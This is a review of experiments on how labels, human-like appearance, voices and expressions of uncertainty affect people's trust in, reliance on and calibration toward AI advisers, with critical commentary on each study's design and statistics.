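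In an initial survey of 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week, those who thought of their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it. This could mean that seeing an AI as a teammate leads people to attribute more of a mind to it, or that people reserve the word "teammate" for systems that already seem to have one.

To test the effect of the label "teammate", researchers asked 485 students to imagine a newcomer joining their team. The newcomer was described as either a human or an AI, and as either a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the AI teammate 4.68 out of 7 for agency and the AI support 4.35, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label did not significantly change ratings of conscious experience. Whether the newcomer was human made a much larger difference, with humans averaging 5.91 for conscious experience and AIs 2.65.

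A further experiment with 505 students used a stronger contrast, calling the AI either a "teammate" or a "tool". Students perceived more agency and conscious experience in the AI when it was called a "teammate". Those who saw more agency in the AI also thought it more useful and were more willing to work with it. Yet when the researchers held perceived mind constant, the word "teammate" made the AI seem less useful and harder to work with, and lowered students' intention to work with it.

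| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

An organisation that picks a label gets both effects together. The two columns add up to a loss on every outcome, before counting any effect through perceived conscious experience. When the researchers looked at the label alone, without the model, it had no significant relationship with two of the three outcomes. It would be misleading to cite one positive path in the model as evidence that "teammate" increases acceptance. The researchers also did not randomly assign how much of a mind people saw in the AI, so the split between the two paths depends on assumptions the experiment could not test.

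Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "support" may offer some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. However, one experiment left out "tool" and the other left out "support", so we do not know whether "support" would avoid the losses found with "teammate".

Imagined scenarios can isolate the effect of a label because everything else in the description can stay the same. They can show first impressions and stated intentions. But the AI in a scenario gives no advice that could be right or wrong, so the scenario cannot measure reliance, calibration or the team's results. Readers of a short description also have little else to judge by, and Harris-Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the label's effect may be largest there. They excluded 45% of the original participants in one experiment and 47% in the other for failing attention or comprehension checks. People who pay as little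 attention to a product's label at work might respond less to it.

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues used a similar method with 217 people, who imagined working with an AI teammate or an AI tool. People who perceived the AI as a teammate felt that the team was more cohesive, especially if they trusted the AI. As in the survey of employees, people's perception of the AI is distinct from the description researchers gave them, and a company controls only the description.

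### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The documents were identical for everyone in the same field. Wiles and colleagues told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and others that a human employee called Alex had. The final sample was 813 managers.

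The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the manager flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if documents contain 15 errors and a manager flags 10 items, 6 of which are real errors, the manager's precision is 0.6, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.48. F1 is closer to a measure of calibration than any questionnaire is, because it falls both when the manager accepts bad work and when they object to good work.

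Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. In this group, F1 was 0.44 with the tool label and about 0.07 (roughly 16%) lower with the AI employee label. With the AI employee label, these managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. A summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives the example of a manager who said in an interview that colleagues had asked why "Kevin", their AI agent, had made a mistake.

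Requests for another review also rose among these managers, from 50% to about 72%. Wiles and colleagues treat this as part of the weaker oversight, since managers may be passing on work they should have checked themselves. But the experiment paid managers for requesting a review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for it when they had caught most. Managers who had checked badly were therefore right to ask for help, and some of the increase may reflect good judgement about their own performance.

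This is suggestive evidence from a small group. In the initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked in organisations with AI agents on their org chart. If the share was similar in the final sample, the finding rests on about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. These organisations were more often large and in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none of them produced the same pattern. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* overstates the finding by reporting that managers review an AI's work less carefully the moment they think of it as a coworker, since most managers in the March 2026 draft of the study did not review it less carefully.

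The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool condition read that they had "recently started" using it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and appeared on the team's chart. A manager might reasonably check a familiar system less. But the human employee had also been there for six months, and managers did not check that person's work less well, so time on the team alone is unlikely to explain the result. It could still matter more for an AI if managers assume that a system still in use after six months must be reliable.

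## Changing the teammate's face, voice and manner

Researchers can also tell every participant that the teammate is an AI and vary only how it looks, sounds or writes. Computers Are Social Actors predicts that people will follow the AI more often if it has a face or a human voice, while the threshold model predicts little change. Designers who don't want to deceive anyone still have to choose the AI's appearance, voice and writing style.

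### Accepting advice from a human-like agent

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) found that people followed an AI more often when it had a human face and voice. Participants guided aircraft to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and enemy fire. An AI teammate suggested routes, which they could accept, reject, ignore or override by steering the aircraft themselves. The analysis covered 31 people, who each played 24 short trials. The teammate's picture showed either a man or a machine, with one, two or three stars for military rank. Participants held two stars, so the teammate was their subordinate, peer or superior. All the teammates gave equally good advice, with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives.

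Participants accepted a recommendation 1,688 times and rejected it, ignored it or took manual control the other 6,507 times. The odds of acceptance were 0.68 times as high with a machine-like teammate as with a human-like one. For a high-ranking teammate on an easy mission with passengers aboard, that works out at about 23% acceptance if the teammate was machine-like and 31% if it was human-like. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high with low-ranking teammates as with high-ranking ones, although Gall and Stanton had expected people to defer to a human-like superior.

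If the regression uses the standard coding, the human-like agents' advantage disappeared for subordinates and reversed for peers when the aircraft carried supplies instead of passengers. The regression also seems to treat the 8,195 decisions as independent, although each person made more than 200 of them, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

It is also unclear whether the human-like agents' faces, voices or offer of help raised acceptance. Before each trial, these agents said "I am here to help the mission succeed" in a synthetic voice, while the machine-like agents stayed silent. The pictures then disappeared until the end of the mission. The experiment had no silent human-like agent or speaking machine-like agent to separate these effects.

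Sharifheravi and colleagues (2020) had earlier used the same simulator and found no significant effect of human-likeness on trust, but they suspected that their avatar was not human-like enough. Gall and Stanton's participants saw a clear difference, rating the human-like agents 4.76 out of 7 for human-likeness and the machine-like ones 2.03.

But a clear difference between agents does not always affect reliance. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for each of eight short medical cases, listened to an AI's recommendation and chose again. They heard two AI voices, an expressive one with audible breaths and hesitations and a flat, mechanical one, and perceived them as markedly different. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed, and the voice had no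 detectable effect on either figure.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, combined several human-like cues. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Three AI advisers commented on each case, either in plain text or with a photograph, a human name and a conversational tone. Participants who disagreed with most of the advisers switched to the majority's answer about equally often in both versions: for income, 64% of the time with the plain advisers and 63% with the human-like ones; for reoffending, 40% and 41%; and for dating, 45% and 52%. None of these differences was significant. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited the human-like group later than the plain one, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

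### Blame

Gall and Stanton also asked participants after each trial to rate from 1 to 7 how responsible the teammate was for errors and problems. Averaged over all missions, participants blamed human-like and machine-like teammates of the same rank about equally. But they blamed human-like superiors more than human-like subordinates, by 0.62 points overall and 0.92 points on hard missions. On hard missions, they also blamed human-like subordinates 0.73 points less than machine-like ones.

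Gall and Stanton's explanation is that people treat a human-like AI superior as they would a human boss, who tends to get more of the blame when a plan fails. They cite an experiment by Hinds and colleagues (2004) in which people blamed robot supervisors more than robot peers or subordinates. However, Gall and Stanton's participants rated all six teammates about the same when asked whether each had been a leader or a follower. Gall and Stanton think participants based these ratings on performance, since some mentioned the stars in their written comments. The three human-like agents also had different hair and eye colours, so participants may have been reacting to a particular face.

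The paper concludes that people take more of the blame when they work with a human-like subordinate. This goes beyond the data, because both questions were about the teammate. Someone who blames the teammate less might instead blame bad luck or the difficulty of the mission.

Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI was responsible for the outcome. Average agreement was below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and adding faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference. The shift in responsibility that Wiles and colleagues found among some managers came from the label "AI employee". Human-like design had no consistent effect on blame across these studies.

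### Good clues and human voices

In larger teams, the quality of the AI's advice mattered much more than its voice. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023) gave 69 people, in 20 teams of three or four, up to 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An AI called the Puzzle Master joined their video call by audio only. It gave six clues at fixed times and could not reply. Half the teams heard helpful clues and half heard misleading ones, such as a claim that a rule depended on the size of the gems when it really depended on the gaps between them. The voice was either a human actor's or plainly computer-generated.

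Helpful clues raised trust by about 16 points with the robotic voice and 12 with the human voice, on a scale from 6 to 30. The voice changed trust by no more than about 2 points, which was not significant. After 30 minutes, teams with helpful clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with misleading ones. Teams with the human voice had reached 0.2 fewer than teams with the robotic voice, which was also not significant.

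By the end, the effect of the agent's helpfulness on performance was no longer significant. Westby and colleagues suggest that teams learned to ignore the bad clues, and several did speed up once they realised the agent was unhelpful. But the estimated gap had only fallen from 1.4 milestones to 1.2, so it may have persisted even if the experiment couldn't reliably detect it. Because every team had an agent, we also cannot tell how much of the gap came from good clues helping and how much from bad clues misleading.

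The finding about voice is also imprecise because the experiment had only 20 teams. At 30 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a human voice ran from about 1.3 fewer milestones to 0.9 more. A large benefit from the human voice is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

### What trust ratings can miss

*Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, describes three experiments in which people identified places from photographs. Each participant led a team with two teammates, an AI and a supposed human, whose answers usually differed from each other. Bailey had prepared both teammates' answers. The "human" was right 30% of the time and the AI either 90% or 60%. Participants saw the correct answer after every photograph, so they could learn how good each teammate was.

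The first experiment compared a warm, chatty AI called Pixie with one that gave brief technical answers. It had 44 participants, 11 in each combination of style and reliability.

| AI's style and accuracy | Correct answers by participants | Influence of the AI (0 = all human, 100 = all AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, 90% | 69% | 69 |
| Technical, 90% | 73% | 77 |
| Warm, 60% | 54% | 65 |
| Technical, 60% | 46% | 62 |

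The AI's style had no significant overall effect on accuracy, but it interacted with reliability. The warm style looked better for the less reliable AI and worse for the more reliable one. The thesis's table of pairwise comparisons appears to have two conditions swapped, because its differences match the averages only if we switch them back. With that correction, the warm and technical styles did not differ significantly at either level of reliability.

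Bailey concludes that participants trusted the human-like AI more when reliability was low, but the evidence is weak. The two AIs with 60% reliability differed in influence by less than 4 points, which was far from significant. When asked directly at the end, participants reported somewhat more trust in the warm one than in the technical one, but this difference was not significant either.

The second experiment, which also appeared as a journal article in 2026, added emojis to the AI's messages. Each participant saw messages with face emojis, with icon emojis such as flags, and with no emojis. They rated their trust in the AI on a slider for every photograph. Average trust was between 63 and 66 out of 100 in all six conditions, and neither the emojis nor the AI's reliability significantly affected trust.

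The result for reliability casts doubt on the slider. One group's AI was wrong four times as often as the other's, and participants saw the evidence after each answer, yet the two groups gave almost the same ratings. A measure that misses such a large difference in reliability could easily miss an effect of emojis. On the questionnaire at the end of each block, the less reliable AI even received higher trust scores. Bailey suggests that news about ChatGPT's failures may have made a poor AI seem familiar, but each reliability group had about 20 people, so the groups may also have used the scale differently.

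Ratings may have been flat because each participant met only one level of reliability and had no better or worse AI for comparison. Both AIs were also far more accurate than the "human". In the third experiment, participants worked with both the 90% and the 60% AI, and average trust was 3 to 6 points higher for the better one, still a small difference given the 30-point gap in accuracy. Lack of comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because answers to the single trust question at the end of the first experiment did differ between the two levels of reliability.

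Participants in the emoji experiment gave more correct answers with the 90% accurate AI, although they reported being influenced equally by both AIs. People who follow two AIs equally often will get more right answers from the better one, so a better team score does not show that people have adjusted how much they rely on each AI.

Face emojis made the less reliable AI more likeable, and both kinds of emoji raised performance ratings for the more reliable AI by 3 or 4 points. Emojis had no significant effect on the number of correct answers.

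The third experiment tested whether people work better with an AI that writes in the style they prefer. Bailey asked 31 people whether they liked teammates to be formal or friendly, and brief or detailed, then gave them an AI with their preferred style, the opposite style or one chosen at random. With the 90% AI, average trust was 73 for the preferred style, 75 for a random style and 64 for the opposite style. The shares of correct answers were 64%, 67% and 55%, respectively. Matching people's preferences therefore had no advantage over choosing a style at random. The opposite style may have reduced trust and correct answers, but everyone in the matched group preferred friendly teammates, while most in the opposite group preferred formal ones, so the groups might have differed even with the same AI.

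### Weak cues and small samples

Few of these experiments measured stated trust, reliance and team results together.

| Experiment | Human-like cue | Stated trust or similar rating | Following the AI | Team results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gall and Stanton | Face and spoken greeting | No trust scale | More often | Not compared |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Voice | No difference in confidence | No difference | No answers scored as correct |
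| Tsuchiya and Baba | Photograph, name and tone | 2 of 30 ratings differed | No difference | No difference |
| Westby and colleagues | Voice | No difference | Not measured | No difference |
| Bailey, first experiment | Name and warm writing | No difference | No overall difference in reported influence | No overall difference |
| Bailey, second experiment | Emojis | No difference | No difference in reported influence | No difference |

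"No difference" here means no significant difference. Only two ratings changed in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. The feeling of deciding for oneself rose in the income task, and perceived usefulness rose in the dating task. With 30 comparisons, we would expect one or two to reach significance by chance.

Researchers who find no effect often suggest that their human-like design was too weak, which is sometimes plausible. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight combinations of photograph, name and writing style. Human-like writing did most to make the AI seem human, a photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and a human name had no effect on its own. The eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the AI seemed. An experiment that changes only the name may therefore barely change how people see the AI.

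The effect of a strong cue can also depend on whether the agent is helpful. Before their main experiment, Westby and colleagues confirmed with 400 people that the robotic voice sounded non-human. During the puzzle, however, the human voice made the agent seem more human only when its clues were misleading. When the clues were helpful, the agent with the robotic voice seemed slightly more human. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected a human-sounding agent to struggle with the puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know the answers.

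But weak cues cannot explain all the null results, because people can notice that an AI seems human without changing how much they rely on it. Participants in the diagnosis experiment clearly noticed the difference between the voices, and Bailey's participants rated Pixie as more human-like than the technical AI. In a separate check, Tsuchiya and Baba found that people saw more emotion or personality in the human-like advisers.

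Small samples are a more general problem. Bailey's first experiment had 11 people in each group. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in writing style. Positive results from small samples are also unreliable. One study in the review by Alipour and colleagues found more trust in a robot with a human voice, but it had only eight participants. The null results from Röthlingshöfer and colleagues and from Tsuchiya and Baba deserve more weight because those studies had more participants and recorded what people chose.

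### Acceptance and calibration

Gall and Stanton's result is the main evidence here that a human-like surface makes people rely on an AI more, but it does not show that they got better at judging when to rely on it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recommendations are right, and that a human face raises the number accepted from 23 to 31. The eight extra routes accepted could all be good or all be bad. Keeping the AI's reliability fixed makes the comparison between agents fair, but distinguishing these cases would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, which the paper does not report.

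The human face might have improved results in the aircraft task even without improving calibration, if the AI was more accurate than the participants. The simulator scored each mission by how many aircraft landed and how quickly, but Gall and Stanton do not compare the scores for human-like and machine-like teammates.

Tsuchiya and Baba report separate rates for cases where the person first disagreed with most of the AI advisers. We can use the averages to estimate d-prime.

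| Task | Advisers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Approximate d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Plain | 65% | 62% | 0.08 |
| Income | Human-like | 64% | 57% | 0.18 |
| Reoffending | Plain | 43% | 32% | 0.29 |
| Reoffending | Human-like | 46% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Dating | Plain | 48% | 42% | 0.15 |
| Dating | Human-like | 55% | 44% | 0.28 |

The estimates were slightly higher for the human-like advisers in all three tasks, but none of the differences in the underlying rates was significant. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong with either design.

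Bailey's first experiment suggests the opposite, though it measured whether people responded to an AI's overall reliability, not whether they could spot individual mistakes. With the technical style, the 90% AI had 15 points more influence than the 60% AI. With the warm style, the gap was under 4 points and not significant. Warm writing may have made people less responsive to the AI's reliability. This would fit an experiment by de Visser and colleagues (2016), described by Gall and Stanton, in which people's trust in more human-like agents started lower but fell less when the agents performed badly.

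Being less responsive may not have hurt Bailey's participants, because even the AI with 60% accuracy was right twice as often as the other teammate. If that teammate had been right 80% of the time, participants would have got fewer answers right by continuing to follow the weak AI.

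## Measuring whether people rely on the AI when it is right

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) compared human-like cues that carried information about an AI's errors with cues that did not. It also measured separately how often participants accepted right and wrong advice, which few experiments on appearance and voice have done.

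### Trust as a prediction

Carter and colleagues were testing the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, or HATEM. In this model, a user predicts how well the AI will perform in the current conditions, then compares that prediction with how it actually performs. The user becomes more confident in their next prediction if the AI performs as expected, but otherwise loses confidence and revises their idea of when the AI fails. With enough experience, they learn to predict the AI's errors and can then accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

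According to HATEM, everything else that affects trust does so by improving these predictions. Someone who knows that an AI is right 90% of the time knows how often it will fail but not when. Each error therefore comes as a surprise, which should make their trust brittle.

A human-like cue should therefore improve calibration only if it conveys something about the AI's likely errors. A face might raise trust at first, because people assume that a human-like machine has human-like abilities, but the extra trust should fade as they see its results. HATEM also predicts that a plainly machine-like signal would work if it carried the same information. Carter and colleagues suggest that a human-like signal may have the advantage of being easy and intuitive to read.

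HATEM defines trust as a person's confidence that they can predict the AI's errors. By this definition, a sailor who knows that an AI always misidentifies ships in fog trusts it completely in fog, even while rejecting everything it suggests. This definition is closer to calibration than to what most trust questionnaires measure.

### Identifying ships through a periscope

Carter and colleagues recruited 98 undergraduates and analysed data from 93, excluding three who failed both attention checks and two who took more than two hours. The students viewed 96 pictures of ships through a simulated periscope, one for each combination of two classes of ship (warship or merchant), eight headings, two distances and three levels of visibility. For each picture, an AI called SAM suggested a class and a heading. Students could accept the suggestion or enter their own answer, and they received immediate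 feedback.

SAM was right about 48 of the 96 ships. For the other 48, it got either the class or the heading wrong, never both. Everyone knew beforehand that SAM worked well in clear conditions, struggled in haze and did worst in fog, especially at long range.

Half the students saw SAM as a humanoid robot, and the others saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. SAM also had one of three voices, all made from recordings of the same man:

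- The monotone voice had no inflection.
- The random voice gave either the class or the heading with a rising inflection, as in a question, and the other with a falling one.
- The informative voice used falling inflections when SAM was right, and a rising inflection for whichever part was wrong.

| Version of SAM | d-prime | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) | Rated human-likeness |
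|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative voice | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 | 2.02 |
| Random voice | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 1.65 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 | 0.93 |
| Robot avatar | 3.06 | 4.93 | 5.36 | 1.46 |
| Camera eye | 2.87 | 4.93 | 5.17 | 1.56 |

For someone with no general tendency to accept or reject advice, a d-prime of 4.54 means accepting about 99% of right suggestions and 1% of wrong ones, while a d-prime of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of right suggestions and 15% of wrong ones. The random voice seemed more human than the monotone one but did not improve calibration.

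The questionnaire results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports "decisive evidence" that the informative voice did better than both other voices on all the trust measures. On the questionnaire, the informative voice clearly beat the monotone voice, but the Bayes factor for its advantage over the random voice was only 1.2. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a difference and no difference, and a value of 1 means they fit both equally well.

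When SAM's voice was informative, students who were better calibrated (those with a higher d-prime) also tended to report more trust, with a correlation of .57, while the correlation was zero with the random voice. This fits HATEM, although each group had only about 30 people. The paper gives exactly the same correlation and Bayes factor for d-prime and confidence in the informative-voice group, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

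### Did students learn when SAM would fail?

HATEM predicts that calibration will improve with experience if people have useful information, and otherwise stay the same. With the informative voice, average d-prime rose from 3.16 in the first 16 trials to 3.85 in the last 16. With the random voice, it barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.70. With the monotone voice, it rose from 1.63 to 2.13, but the evidence was inconclusive about whether this was a real improvement.

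The overall average of 4.54 for the informative voice is puzzling because it is higher than the figures for both the first and last blocks. If it is a simple average of six blocks, the middle four must have averaged about 5.1, and calibration got worse towards the end. Otherwise, Carter and colleagues must have calculated the overall average and the block figures differently.

Students in the other two groups could also have predicted every error from the picture, whatever the voice, if they had noticed how SAM's accuracy depended on visibility and range. SAM was always right in clear conditions, always wrong in fog and right half the time in haze. Across all three conditions, it was right two-thirds of the time at short range and a third of the time at long range. These figures fit together only if SAM was right about every nearby ship in haze and wrong about every distant one.

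The monotone group may have been starting to learn this pattern, which would fit HATEM's general account but not the prediction that the group would not change. Students could also, in principle, have used the pattern to work out everything the informative voice told them. The voice saved them that effort, which helps someone busy with a task, but it did not reveal hidden errors.

### Was it the human voice or the information?

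The experiment had no machine-like version of the informative signal. SAM could have shown an amber light beside the doubtful part of its answer, and HATEM predicts that this would have helped. We therefore don't know whether a human-like voice conveys doubt any better or worse than a machine-like signal. Carter and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in which a shrugging cartoon character showed that a car's automation was unsure. People calibrated their trust better with the character, but it too was compared only with no signal.

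SAM's inflection was also a perfect signal, because the researchers set it according to whether the answer was right. There were only two classes of ship, so a student who heard doubt about "warship" knew to enter "merchant" and keep the heading. No real AI has access to the answer key. If the inflection had been right 80% of the time and students had only followed it, their d-prime would have been about 1.7, lower than the monotone group's. To do better, they would have had to combine the voice with their own view of the ship, and the experiment did not test how well people do that.

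Only the students who heard the informative voice were trained in it. They learned that SAM expressed certainty and uncertainty, and had to identify six example inflections correctly before starting. Carter and colleagues' suggestion that people find such a voice natural is therefore hard to judge, since an untrained group might have missed the signal or taken longer to trust it.

The random voice was also an imperfect comparison because it always expressed doubt about one part of the answer, while the informative voice sounded sure of both parts half the time. Students may have learned to ignore the random voice because it never sounded fully confident. A closer match would have used the informative voice's mix of inflections in a random order.

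The result for appearance has a different problem, which is that the avatar may not have seemed especially human to the students who worked with it. They did not rate SAM as more human-like than students who worked with the camera eye did. The questionnaire did detect differences between the voices, so it was not simply insensitive. Carter and colleagues then showed both pictures to another 17 people, who rated the avatar as much more human-like. They conclude that people need something to compare it with, but each student in the experiment saw only one picture. The result suggests that this avatar did not help, but a more convincing face might have had some effect.

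Carter and colleagues do not report how many ships each group classified correctly. An informative voice should have raised that number, at least for errors of class, but a student who rejects bad advice in thick fog must still work out which of eight ways the ship is facing.

### Trust that survives mistakes

In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better with the more human-like agents, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience, and the effect was larger when there was more uncertainty. This is closer to the opposite of HATEM's prediction that experience will gradually remove any advantage that comes from looking human. According to Gall and Stanton, trust in the human-like agents also started lower.

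Resilience is useful if people would otherwise abandon a good AI after one mistake. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and the AI is right 90% of the time. After the AI makes an error, a human-like design keeps the person's acceptance of both right and wrong advice 20 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. By the formula for equal changes in acceptance, the team's accuracy rises by 6 percentage points.

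But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 30%, the team loses 6 points from the same extra acceptance. In these experiments the advice was getting worse, so people had good reason to lose trust. A smaller decline in trust might mean that they started with more realistic expectations and had less to correct. It might also mean that they were slower to notice the AI failing or more willing to excuse it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how much right and wrong advice people accepted at each stage. Preferably, they would also let the AI's accuracy recover to see whether trust recovered too.

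The effect of uncertainty is just as ambiguous. Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt is reasonable when there is little evidence about whether it is right, but a human-like face is a poor reason to do so.

De Visser and colleagues also gave the agents human-like ways of repairing trust after a mistake, such as apologising. This largely removed the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human. Designers who want trust to survive mistakes may therefore not need to make an agent look human. However, an apology does not make the next answer more accurate, and it helps people calibrate their trust only if it includes something like "I often get these wrong".

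The basic finding may not be robust. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each agent's accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the replication found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. If the words were evenly divided, participants saw only six per agent at each level of accuracy, so the middle two levels differed by one right answer. This gave both participants and researchers very little evidence to work with.

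### "I'm not sure, but..."

A language model can express doubt through wording alone. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most could not answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, the answers never expressed doubt. For the other two, half of the answers began with doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

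Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would begin with doubt. The wording therefore carried no information about whether an answer was right.

| Group and type of answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Approximate d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 1.1 |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 89% | 33% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 44% | 1.3 |
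| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% | 0.9 |

The d-primes are estimates from these percentages, which include every answer that matched the AI's, even if the person would have given it anyway. The "No AI" group never saw the AI's answers, so its figure reflects what people could find out for themselves.

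Overall, people who saw the AI express doubt in the first person answered 73% of questions correctly, while those who saw no doubt answered 64% correctly. They also agreed with the AI less often (75% against 81%). A general drop in agreement could not explain the gain in accuracy, because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions. Someone who agreed less often with right and wrong answers alike would lose as many points as they gained.

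This is hard to reconcile with HATEM, because random doubt cannot help anyone predict an error. The doubt probably prompted people to check the answers, and the information came from their searches rather than from the wording. In the first-person group, people did their own web search in an estimated 34% of responses to answers that expressed doubt, compared with 23% for other answers. SAM's random inflections could not have worked this way, because students could consult only the picture in front of them.

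The AI's expressions of doubt also seem to have made people more careful in general, because d-prime in the first-person group was about the same whether or not an answer included doubt. This breakdown was exploratory, and each person answered only eight questions. Over a longer period, people might notice that the doubt was uninformative and stop checking.

There is little evidence that "I'm not sure" works because it sounds human. Only the first-person wording produced a significant improvement over expressing no doubt, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. All three AI groups also rated the system as similarly human-like. The first-person wording may have worked by attributing the doubt to the AI. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal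 group, who more often blamed the question or the available information.

Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a program called ShapeBot in which reliance was affected by both the grammatical person ("I think" or "ShapeBot thinks") and the strength of the claim ("thinks" or "knows"). They warn that if the first person makes doubt more persuasive, it may also make unjustified confidence more persuasive.

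The group that became more accurate was also the least willing to use the system again. Its members rated their intention to use it at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no expressions of doubt and 3.4 for those who saw impersonal ones. A company that chose between these designs by asking customers which they would use might well reject the one that helped most. The group with no AI was the most accurate, getting 74% right, and took less time. That is partly because the AI was designed to be wrong half the time.

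### Later work on wording and uncertainty

Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty signals for a whole answer, for the relations it asserts and for individual tokens (words or parts of words). Token-level signals made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Relation-level signals led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, while reporting that they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, doubt prompted people to check elsewhere, but a detailed display can apparently reduce checking if people treat it as a substitute.

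Citations carry a similar risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but citations also raised trust when the sources only weakly supported the answer. This may happen because people often don't open the sources. In Kim and colleagues' study, people said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

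People also respond to small differences in wording in ways a designer might not expect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening words | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
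| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, people treated "not 100% sure" much like "not sure", although an AI that is 95% sure could truthfully say either. If a model adds such a phrase to most of its answers out of caution, people may reject a lot of good advice.

The more common problem seems to be that models express too little doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research by Ulmer and others which found that language models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. In 2023 work by Harsha and others, models' stated confidence averaged 94% whatever the quality of their explanations. Confidence scores that don't vary with quality can't help people predict errors, although the models tested are now old.

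### Partners with different levels of confidence

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues at the University of Essex tested an overconfident AI in a game about containing a pandemic. Each of the 20 participants worked with an AI to divide limited resources among infected cities. The person and the AI each chose one of two amounts and stated their confidence, and the team used the more confident player's choice. The experiment had two AIs that made identical choices, but one reported confidence 10 percentage points higher than the other.

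People who played with the overconfident AI gradually became more confident, but their decisions did not improve and the team did no better or worse. The more confident player's choice won, so an overconfident AI should have got its way more often, but people's rising confidence may have cancelled out its advantage. Participants could not decline the AI's advice in the usual sense, so the experiment is better evidence of how confidence spreads between partners than of reliance.

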